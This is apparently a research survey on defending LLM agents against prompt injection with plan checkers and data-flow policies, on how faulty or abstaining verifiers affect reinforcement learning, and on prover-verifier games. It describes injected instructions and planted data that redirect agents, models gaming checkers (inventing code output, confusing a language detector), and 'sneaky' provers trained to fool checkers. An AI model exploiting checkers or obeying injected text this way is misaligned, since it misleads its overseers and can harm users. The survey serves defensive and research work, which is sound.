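Software agents read emails and web pages and then act for a user, for example by sending messages or paying bills. An attacker can hide instructions in the text an agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Some defences use a second language model to judge each action, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify it.

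CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, gives the checker a program to examine. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call.

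One of their example plans looks like this in simplified form:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
email = extract(messages, "Bob's email address")
send_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

A hidden instruction in the channel can't add a step to this plan, because the planning model never sees the messages. But the instruction can still make the second model return the attacker's address. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block a message to that address, but it also blocks the plan when there is no attack, because the address still comes from untrusted text. A denial therefore shows that an attacker could have influenced the address, but not whether one did. If the plan took Bob's address from a trusted directory, the policy would allow the message.

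#### Deciding the whole plan in advance

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) designed a plan language so that a model could write it reliably and a checker could decide whether a plan is safe without running it. A plan can only retrieve a stored result, call a tool, extract data from text, show something to the user, branch or loop. The language has no arithmetic or user-defined functions, so the source of every value is visible in the text of the plan.

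Each value has a confidentiality level *C* and an integrity level *I*, which measures how far the system trusts it. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*s*) ≥ *I*(*d*)

A value made from several others takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. A summary of a private report and a public web page is therefore both private and untrusted. Actions also inherit the labels of the data that decides whether they run. If an untrusted email determines which branch runs, the checker treats every action in both branches as untrusted.

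Agents following these rules complete far fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack. The CaMeL figures come from a rerun in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).

| System and tasks | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking tasks only | about 75% | 37.5% |
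| SPA, all tasks | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, tasks split over several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |

In the second row, the checker stopped about 53% of all trials, usually because a plan passed the output of an untrusted tool to a more sensitive tool. Many legitimate tasks require this, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

The checks added little security in this test. Without them, 4 of 949 attacks on SPA succeeded, and with them none did. Writing the plan before reading any untrusted text had already stopped the rest. But these attacks mostly plant instructions, while the flow checks guard against planted data, such as a false account number on the invoice. A benchmark with more planted-data attacks would probably show a larger benefit from the checks.

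Reported completion rates for CaMeL on AgentDojo vary a lot. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) quotes 67%, but a rerun in *SecureClaw* (2026) completed only 29 of 97 tasks (30%). Two less restrictive systems each completed 59. CaMeL was the only one of the three to stop all 629 attacks; the others let through 4 and 24.

#### Planning around the policy

Part of the loss comes from how agents plan. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, which chooses one action at a time. If an ordinary agent reads an untrusted email, everything it does afterwards is suspect. FIDES puts the email in a variable instead, and the planning model sees only the variable's name. It can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model extract a narrowly defined answer from it. With policy checks on, FIDES completed 8% more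 AgentDojo tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the checks off, the extra machinery reduced its task completion by 6.3%.

Costa and colleagues also define the tasks that suit a fixed plan, calling a task *data independent* if one sequence of actions works whatever the data are. "Send my manager a summary of my emails" can fit this definition, since the text of the emails changes the summary but not the steps. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" does not, because the steps are in the data. A planner that never reads the data can't do the second task.

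PRUDENTIA, an agent that builds on FIDES, takes the policy into account while planning, so it proposes fewer actions that the checker would refuse. A person decides on any that the checker still refuses. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), tracking labels alone reduced the number of these decisions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without reducing the number of completed tasks. However, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), changing how groups of agents share tools and information restored only part of the lost performance.

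Fixed plans are harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a click can do anything from closing a window to deleting a file. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write every likely contingency into the plan beforehand. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. This approach kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance, even without any policy on data flows.

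### Proving that an agent follows the rules

Data-flow labels can't express a rule such as "check that the passenger has not flown before cancelling the ticket". He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use Dafny to check plans against rules about the order of actions. One faulty plan for an airline agent runs roughly as follows:

```
booking = look_up(reservation)
hours = hours_since(booking.time)
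if hours <= 24: cancel(reservation)
else: refuse the request
```

The airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only after a check that no flight has been flown. The plan follows the first rule but omits the check. Soteria adds a log of tool calls to the plan and uses Dafny to try to prove that, on every path through the plan, each cancellation comes after a check on the same reservation has returned "true". Dafny can't prove this, so the planning model receives the failed rule and revises the plan, with up to eight retries. If some rules remain unproved, the agent proceeds with the best plan it has, and a run-time monitor blocks any call that would break a rule.

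Dafny accepted GPT-5.4-mini's plans far more often when the model could call ready-made, verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. With these sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write each plan in one piece. Dafny checks a call to a sub-plan using only what the sub-plan requires and guarantees, so the model has less to get right.

On 50 airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without a safeguard completed 64%, but only 52% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 88%, all within the rules. Most of the improvement over unverified plans seems to come from the monitor. For GPT-5.4-mini, adding the Dafny check to an unverified plan raised success from 44% to 46%, a difference of one task. Sub-plans raised it to 50%, and the monitor raised it to 60%. On a set of longer computer tasks, Soteria reduced the share Opus completed from 30.2%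 to 18.6%, although without Soteria Opus completed only 11.6% within the rules.

Soteria had no violations in any test, which is good evidence that the monitor works, but not that its 24 formal rules capture the airline's policy. The monitor blocks whatever those rules forbid, and He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

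### When doing nothing is not safe

| | What an acceptance guarantees | What the model must get right | What happens without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAL | Every action can run, and the goal holds at the end | The starting state and the effects of actions | Nobody carries out the plan |
| Fail-safe driving | No collision on the way to a state that stays safe | Sensor errors, the car's own dynamics, and what other traffic can do | The car follows its last verified plan |
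| CaMeL and SPA | Data reach a tool only if the policy allows it | The labels, the policies and the descriptions of tools | The tool call or the whole plan does not run |

The guarantees leave out different things. VAL ignores side effects that the goal doesn't mention. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the safety rule for driving. A data-flow policy allows an agent to pay the wrong bill if all the data are trusted. CaMeL also doesn't prevent every leak. In an example from Tallam and Miller, a secret number sets how many times a loop sends a harmless request, so anyone who counts the requests learns the number.

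Refusing a delivery plan does little harm while the truck is parked, but a car on a motorway can't just stop computing, and even a controlled stop may be dangerous there. *SanDRA* therefore allows the fail-safe plan to end by handing control to a cruise controller that engineers have proved correct.

Agents that check each action as it comes up can get stuck halfway. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight and then find that the policy blocks it from booking a new one, which leaves the customer worse off than if the agent had finished or never started. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that restarting a stuck agent can also repeat actions it has already taken. Checking the whole plan first avoids both problems, if the tools behave as described.

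Refusing a plan doesn't help when inaction is dangerous. Nikolaou and colleagues discuss a security agent that must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the plan lacks the approval step, refusing it enforces the rule but may leave an infected computer connected. Their system can also check rules about what must eventually happen, for example that every open incident is resolved or passed to a response team. It checks a simplified version of the plan in which any loop may stop after any number of rounds, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. When it rejects a plan, it gives the planning model an example run that breaks the rule, which the model can use to add the missing step.

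The driving systems have an advantage here, because they verify the default before they need it. An agent could work in a similar way if the checker accepted a plan only when every point along it had a proven way to finish or to back out. For the flight change, that might mean reserving the new seat before cancelling the old one. Soteria does some of this by proving that a plan always has a next step and by requiring its sub-plan for cancellations to leave the reservation either cancelled or unchanged. But if a tool returns something its description rules out, the proof no longer applies, and Soteria aborts the task at whatever point it has reached.

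## What does a model learn from a checker that is silent or wrong?

A training reward has to be a number, and most training systems give an abstention zero, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one specification. Six are correct, but the checker accepts only two of them and abstains on the other four. In GRPO, a common training method, a program's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The average here is 0.25, so the two accepted programs score +1.73 and the other six score −0.58. Training therefore penalizes the four correct programs the checker abstained on as much as the two wrong ones, making the model less likely to write any of them.

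*VeriLogic* (2026) describes a model that answers logic questions and tries up to four times to prove its answer in Lean. If every attempt fails, the system does not treat this as evidence that the right answer is "unknown".

### How abstentions change the style of correct answers

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the effect builds up. Suppose an AI system writes answers in several styles. Each training step multiplies a style's share of the answers by *e*^(*ηr*), where *r* is the style's average reward and *η* is the training rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for a training step that optimizes reward with a penalty for moving far from the current model.

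Take two styles that are both always correct. The checker accepts 90% of answers in the first style and 30% in the second, and the first style starts with a share of 10%. At a rate of 1, each step multiplies the ratio between the styles by *e*^(0.9 − 0.3). After five steps, the ratio is

(10/90) × *e*^(5 × 0.6) = 2.23

The first style's share is now 2.23/3.23, or about 69%. Coverage has risen from 36% to about 71%, although the system is no more accurate than before.

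Subtracting the group's average from every reward changes nothing here, because it multiplies every share by the same factor. Training only on accepted answers, as Wilf and colleagues did, does not prevent the shift either. At the start, the first style makes up 10% of all answers but 25% of accepted ones, so a system that copied the accepted answers exactly would reach 25% in one round. Real training may be slower. In Rad and colleagues' version without the penalty, a style's growth also depends on its current share, so rare styles grow more slowly.

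### When a wrong style takes over

Adding a third style that is always wrong and starts with a 5% share leaves 85% for the second style. The outcome depends on how often the checker accepts the wrong style and on which correct styles compete with it. In the last row, the system never writes in the first style, so the second starts at 95%.

| Correct styles available | Checker accepts the wrong style | Wrong share after 5 steps | Wrong share after 20 steps |
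|---|---|---|---|
| Both | never | 0.4% | 0% |
| Both | 60% of the time | 7% | 0.1% |
| Both | always | 37% | 79% |
| Only the second | 60% of the time | 19% | 96% |

In the long run, the system settles on the wrong style if the checker accepts that style more often than it accepts any correct style the system writes. A sound checker never accepts the wrong style, so the system settles on a correct one as long as the checker accepts some correct answers. But if a checker is slightly unsound, abstaining on correct answers makes its wrong acceptances more dangerous. If it accepts the wrong style 60% of the time, the system will still settle on a correct style that is accepted 90% of the time, but not on one that is accepted only 30% of the time.

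In the third row, the acceptance rate climbs from 40% to 98% while the share of correct answers falls from 95% to 21%. A developer watching only the reward would think training was succeeding. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no analysis of the training record can reliably reveal the problem if the record's only evidence of correctness is the checker's verdicts, because the same checker would produce the same record if every accepted answer were right. The proof assumes a checker that accepts all correct answers, but letting the checker abstain would not help, since abstentions add no information about which acceptances are wrong.

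### Random errors

Rad and colleagues summarise a checker with one number, *J*, which is the true-positive rate (coverage) minus the false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts). Their theory predicts that the model's accuracy rises when *J* is positive, stays the same when it is zero, and falls when it is negative. A sound checker accepts no wrong outputs, so its *J* equals its coverage, and even one that usually abstains should improve accuracy.

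One experiment tested the effect of wrong verdicts by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try. A test suite's verdicts served as the truth, and some of them were flipped at random.

| Coverage | Wrong programs accepted | *J* | Solved on the first try after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
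| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The third row is in effect a sound checker that abstains on 70% of correct programs, and it still gave 40% of the improvement that a perfect checker gave. The lenient checker in the fourth row has the same *J* but did worse. A possible reason is that, in Rad and colleagues' equation, the speed of learning is *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. At the starting accuracy, that standard deviation is about 0.19 for the abstaining checker and 0.44 for the lenient one, so a model should learn more than twice as fast at first with the abstaining checker.

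The theory also predicts that noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones. These runs stopped after 1,410 steps, well before any noisy run had caught up, so they don't test that prediction. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions.

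### Errors with a pattern

An abstaining checker's errors are systematic because its verdict depends on the form of the output. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones. They trained two models for 500 steps on sums of long decimal numbers, then measured each model's accuracy on new sums.

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
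|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

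Both models learned to leave out the formatting mark and lost almost no performance. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to do its sums in Chinese and then improved as usual, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Of these experiments, Qwen's switch to Chinese is the closest to the shift in the simple model, because Qwen changed the form of its answers to suit the checker. The test also shows that a shift towards what a checker accepts need not make answers easier for people to read.

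Wrong acceptances did more damage, and their effect depended on what else appeared in answers with the accepted pattern. The polite word usually appeared alongside correct working, so rewarding it left the model's arithmetic partly intact. Rewarding the programming word led the models to write code and then make up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of short phrases and found that the effect depended most on how common the phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were more or less accurate than average.

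The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the model's final performance. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the model ended up worse, apparently because it learned to aim too high or too low. How often the checker accepted a pattern also mattered. The programming word ruined both models when it always earned the reward, but neither learned to use it when it earned the reward only half the time.

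### Errors in an ordinary test suite

Egashira and colleagues introduced errors deliberately, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied existing errors, with the main analyses fixed in advance. MBPP, a standard set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks for 400 steps, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the extended tests.

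The original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward, but this barely harmed the models' abilities. On 292 unseen tasks, the models trained with the extra tests were ahead by only 0.20 points, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely. Zhang then checked all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were wrong, and the rest had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test or a time limit. For two other small models, the shares of wrong programs were 45% and 63%.

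The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training. For most of the tasks where rewarded programs persistently failed these tests, the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so the weak tests seem to have passed existing mistakes without causing new ones.

These results are compatible with a collapse to 0.6% because the checkers' errors differ in how many tasks a model can exploit in the same way. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, one word earned the reward on every sum. A weak MBPP test rewards a particular wrong program on one task, and learning that program doesn't help on the next. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. A command that makes a program checker assume an unproved step, like the one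 Philipp's agent used, would work on almost any task. So would leaving whatever is hard to prove out of a specification, a habit Yan and colleagues observed. Both are more worrying than one weak specification in a large collection.

Zhang's models were small and the runs short, and a larger model might find a habit that works across many weak test suites.

### Does silence teach models to avoid hard or unusual solutions?

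Checkers may fail most often on the hardest problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without an answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. One cause is that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own answers are more often wrong on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake behind 39.1% of the wrongful rejections.

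Difficulty had no clear effect on how often the judges caught wrong answers. If a judge accepts 40% of wrong answers at every difficulty level, *J* is 0.59 on the easiest quarter and 0.11 on the hardest. If it accepted more than 51% of wrong answers, training on the hardest quarter would push the model toward wrong answers.

This probably makes a model learn hard problems slowly, or not at all if the checker rejects every answer, as Egashira and colleagues point out for whole subjects. It does not directly teach the model to avoid hard problems, because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem and the model does not choose which problems it gets.

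Unusual solutions are at greater risk of being trained away, because training compares them with ordinary solutions to the same problem. Suppose the task is to find a value in a sorted list. A model could look at every element in turn or repeatedly halve the list, which is much faster. If the checker can prove the first method correct but abstains on the second, training favours the slower program unless the specification also requires speed.

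None of these studies measured whether this happens. Zhou and colleagues' study used language models as judges outside training. Most were far weaker than current models, and a program checker abstains for different reasons than a language model does. A fair test would need a comparison run with a perfect checker, because unusual solutions may disappear even with one. In Rad and colleagues' theory, a model trained with a perfect checker still settles on whichever correct approach was most common at the start.

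### What to do about undecided answers

Ma and colleagues' partial credit reduces the problem, because a correct program with an unfinished proof still earns some reward. But it also makes the reward harder to interpret. Tan warns that a rising reward curve shows progress with the checker and may not mean that more programs are verified.

#### A separate reward for abstentions

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, tested several rewards for undecided cases on mathematics problems. The model answers each problem eight times, and their system tries to prove the most common answer in Lean. If it succeeds, every attempt with that answer earns a reward. If it fails, a fallback rule applies. They compared four rules on three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The scores here are averages over the models and nine benchmarks:

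| Reward when Lean reaches no verdict | Average score |
|---|---|
| Zero for every attempt | 35.8 |
| Reward a randomly chosen answer | 31.7 |
| Reward the most common answer anyway | 31.0 |
| ResZero, their own rule | 37.1 |

The untrained models averaged 27.1, and training with an answer key raised the average to 37.0. Assigning zero worked fairly well because all eight attempts at a problem received it, so the model learned nothing from that problem. The experiment therefore doesn't test the harm in the opening example, where undecided programs compete with accepted ones.

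ResZero sets aside the most common answer and rewards the others according to how many attempts agree on them. Suppose five attempts give one answer, two give another and one gives a third. Each of the five gets about −0.002, each of the two gets +0.108, and the last gets −0.204. It is odd that this helps, since the only support for the second answer is that two attempts agree on it. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model continuing to try a wider variety of answers.

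#### A second checker

Another remedy is to send undecided answers to a second checker. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which runs a small language model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. TinyV raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Its developers did not report how often the small model accepts wrong answers.

For an exact checker, there is a further cost. The pressure that penalises correct but undecided programs is also what teaches a model to write programs the checker can decide, and a good second checker removes most of it. Return to the two correct styles and suppose that a second checker approves 90% of the correct answers on which the first abstains:

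| Reward for an answer only the second checker approves | First style after 5 steps | First checker's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 52% |
| 1 | 13% | 38% |

Half credit looks like a sensible compromise. It also limits the damage if the second checker is easy to fool. A wrong style that the first checker never accepts and the second always approves would earn 0.5, less than either correct style. With full credit, it would earn 1 and eventually become the dominant style. These figures come from the simple model, and none of the experiments above tried half credit.

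#### Occasional access to the truth

Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Models that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed when the perfect checker was used once every ten steps, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models mostly kept the habit that the faulty checker had rewarded and learned to combine it with correct work.

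Moya and colleagues instead check the correctness of some accepted answers and use the results to adjust training. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced wrong acceptances and raised accuracy. The checks need not be spread evenly across tasks. Zhang ran both sets of tests on 16 solutions per task from the untrained model, and could predict fairly well on which tasks training would later reward programs that fail the extra tests (a rank correlation of 0.80). Before training, a developer could study abstentions in the same way by collecting the programs on which the checker reaches no verdict, finding out which are correct, and seeing what they have in common.

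## What if the checker is itself a trained model?

Most of what language models write has no formal specification. The answer to a word problem, for example, has to follow from a question in ordinary language, and no program analyser can check whether it does. A checker for such text has to be a trained model, and another model can learn to exploit its errors, as the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiments did. A possible defence is to keep training the checker on outputs that another model writes to fool it.

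### A game between a prover and a checker

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set this up as a game. The checker must answer a yes-or-no question that it can't answer alone, and a more capable model, the prover, sends it a message. If *q* is the probability that the checker gives to "yes" after reading the message, the two players have these losses:

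- The checker loses −log *q* if the right answer is "yes" and −log(1 − *q*) if it is "no", so it does best by being right.
- The prover loses −log *q* in both cases, so it does best when the checker says "yes", whatever the truth.

Anil and colleagues wanted good protocols between a prover and a checker to emerge from training without anyone designing them. In one of their tests, the checker must decide whether a 10-by-10 image contains a blue plus sign, but it can see only part of the image. In a good protocol, the prover sends coordinates and the checker says "yes" only if it finds a blue plus there. An honest prover can then always prove a true claim, and no message can make the checker accept a false one.

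Whether they do depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the checker does, the prover looks for the best message against the checker's rule, so the checker does worse if any message can wrongly produce a "yes". The checker's best choice is a rule that no message can fool and that an honest prover can satisfy. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version are exactly the sound and complete protocols, as long as the players' available strategies include one.

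If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common. Without information, the checker outputs *q* = 0.5, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages were informative enough for the checker to output 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, the prover's average loss would rise to 1.20, because a confident "no" raises its loss more than a confident "yes" lowers it.

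When both players choose their strategies simultaneously, the good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the checker ignores every message, because neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. The game also fails if the checker sees the question before choosing its strategy. It can then choose "always say yes" when the answer is "yes", without learning to check anything.

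Anil and colleagues trained the prover and checker together, because calculating one player's best response inside the other's training takes a lot of computation. To test whether they had reached a good equilibrium, they froze the checker and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by adjusting the messages directly. On the image task, the checker accepted every true claim, and at least 99% of the claims it accepted were true. A checker trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer had never needed to check anything, and it accepted every false claim under the same attacks.

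### The equilibrium theorem for written solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI adapted the game so that a checker judges whole solutions to mathematics problems. The checker scores each solution from 0 to 1, and should give 1 to correct solutions and 0 to incorrect ones. The prover is a single model with two roles. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that get high scores, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect solutions that get high scores.

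Their theorem needs two conditions on the prover's reward. A solution that fits the role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a higher score must earn more. If the checker commits first, the players are then in equilibrium exactly when two properties hold:

- *Completeness:* the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the checker gives each of those solutions a score of 1.
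- *Soundness:* the checker gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover could write.

This completeness is weaker than that of a complete checker, which accepts every correct output. Here, the checker only has to accept arguments in the form the helpful prover uses, and it may reject the same arguments in any other form. The theorem therefore describes a prover and a checker that have converged on a shared form, much as a programmer learns to write code in a form the eBPF verifier accepts.

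The proof of soundness assumes that a prover can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions. If the checker gave some incorrect solution a score above 0, a sneaky prover could switch to that solution and earn more, so the players would not be in equilibrium. But a real language model can represent only some mappings, and training finds only some of those, so a flaw in the checker can survive because no prover has found it. The proof also assumes that the checker's loss is zero at equilibrium, which requires that a perfect checker be available. That is doubtful when the checker is much weaker than the prover. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't match the theory exactly and that training might not reach an equilibrium.

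### Rounds of retraining

They used models from the GPT-4 family and school word problems with known answers. In the main run, the checker had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round had two stages:

1. A fresh copy of the small model learned to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the untrained prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
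2. A fresh copy of the large model then trained against this checker, with a prompt assigning it one of the two roles. A conventional program compared its final answers with the known ones.

Only the collection of solutions carried over from one round to the next.

The reward combined correctness with the checker's score, which in practice could be any number. For each problem and role, the prover wrote several solutions, and the system subtracted their average score from each one's score. A solution that was not above average earned −1, whether or not it was correct. One above average earned its adjusted score if it fitted the role and lost that amount if it didn't. Four solutions with invented scores show the effect:

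| Solution | Score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that fails to convince the checker earns as little as an unconvincing wrong one, and less than the moderately convincing wrong one in the second row. This breaks the theorem's first condition. But a reward designed to meet the conditions worked worse. It gave solutions that fitted the role the checker's score, and gave the rest −2. Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles drifted into different styles, so the checker could tell them apart without looking for mistakes. A very small classifier could easily separate the two roles' solutions throughout that run, but with the first reward it could hardly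 do so by the last round.

#### Did the checker become harder to fool?

The sneaky role needed more and more training to fool each new checker. This could have been a side effect of sharing one model with the helpful role, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate provers purely to attack, using three different rewards. Against checkers a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack after the first round succeeded within the limit of 8,000 training steps. Against checkers a thousandth of its size, two of the three kinds of attack kept working for several more rounds. These experiments measure how much effort an attack takes, and a longer or cleverer attack might still succeed.

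The method failed at both extremes of checker size. With a checker a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable, and the prover became weak and hard to follow. For example, one of its solutions to a problem about a father's age began by repeatedly stating that it would introduce useful notation, and gave 385 dollars as the answer. With a checker as large as the prover, the prover was accurate, but its solutions were again hard to follow and the checker did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small checker can't verify the solutions, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a checker like itself. They can't rule out poor tuning as the cause, because they tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for only one checker size.

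### Could people follow the solutions?

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 paid reviewers to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The reviewers saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the untrained prover, from the helpful prover after each round, and from a prover trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues left out four reviewers who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments.

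The prover trained only for right answers solved the most problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Reviewers judged them less accurately and more slowly than the untrained prover's. Reviewers judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them about as well as the untrained prover's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for right answers, a loss known as the legibility tax.

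This is good evidence that training against a small model can preserve readability for people, at least in school mathematics. The evidence for a second claim, that people find the later sneaky solutions harder to catch, is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten reviewers, working under a one-minute limit, all saw the earliest rounds first, over the course of a month. Their accuracy fell from round to round, but they may just have been getting tired. GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the sneaky solutions give the claim some support. The average portion became sounder over the rounds while the worst one stayed bad, as expected if the errors were becoming more localised.

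In the same pilot, human reviewers judged solutions from a prover rewarded only for the checker's score, with no roles and no comparison with the right answer. The reviewers did not become significantly better at judging these solutions. If that result were solid, it would suggest that the roles matter for readability, but it has the same flaw.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve a problem and another to rewrite the solution in checkable form. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ran simulations in which one model defended an answer and another challenged it, using two sets of very hard questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The challenger rejected most of the wrong answers that the first model was told to defend. But whether the answers it accepted without revision were more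 accurate than the others depended on the questions and the pair of models. The simulations involved no human reviewers, so they provide little evidence about whether Kirchner and colleagues' human result would hold on harder problems.

### Training against a fixed checker

For some tasks, a developer can avoid using a learned checker. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model, the prover, to convince a checker that its answers are correct. People write this checker by hand and prove it sound. The checker may ask the prover questions and use random numbers, so it may accept a wrong answer, but with a small probability of at most *s*. This bound holds for every input and every prover, even one that has unlimited computing power and knows the checker's code, so no amount of training can raise the rate of wrongful acceptance above *s*.

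As a test, Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. A short certificate for such an answer consists of two multipliers. For 42 and 12, the answer 6 could come with 1 and −3, because

42 × 1 + 12 × (−3) = 6

The checker confirms that 6 divides both 42 and 12 and that the sum is right. Any number that divides both must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

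The guarantee about the model is weaker than the one about the checker because it holds only on average. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if, on questions drawn from a given source, it gives an answer and convinces the checker with probability at least β. Its answers are correct with probability at least β − *s*. With β = 0.9 and *s* = 0.01, at least 89% of answers are correct. The user also learns which answers to rely on, though a rejected answer may still be right.

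They propose two ways to train such a model. In the first, it imitates dialogues that ended in acceptance. In the second, it produces its own dialogues and learns only from the accepted ones, as Wilf and colleagues' model did with Verus. The second method can't start from a model whose dialogues are never accepted, so a developer may need to begin with the first. Where proofs are hard to find, it can help to work backwards. For example, the prime factors of *p* − 1 are useful for showing that a number *p* is prime, but they can be very hard to find. A developer can instead pick the factors first, multiply them, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime.

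In principle, such checkers exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. But someone has to define the right answer precisely, so the method can't replace a learned checker for explanations in ordinary language.

### Letting the checker ask questions

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, keep the learned checker but let it question the prover over several rounds. They found that Anil and colleagues' theorem depends on tight restrictions on the players' strategies. Without these, being an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be reliable. Their own game restores the link between equilibrium and reliability by basing each player's loss on the worst case instead of the average. But they trained their models to minimise average error on a sample, so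 this result doesn't cover those models.

In one experiment that shows why questions can help, a checker had to decide whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. The checker could pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, which it couldn't do if the prover sent only one message. With several rounds, the checker learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly.

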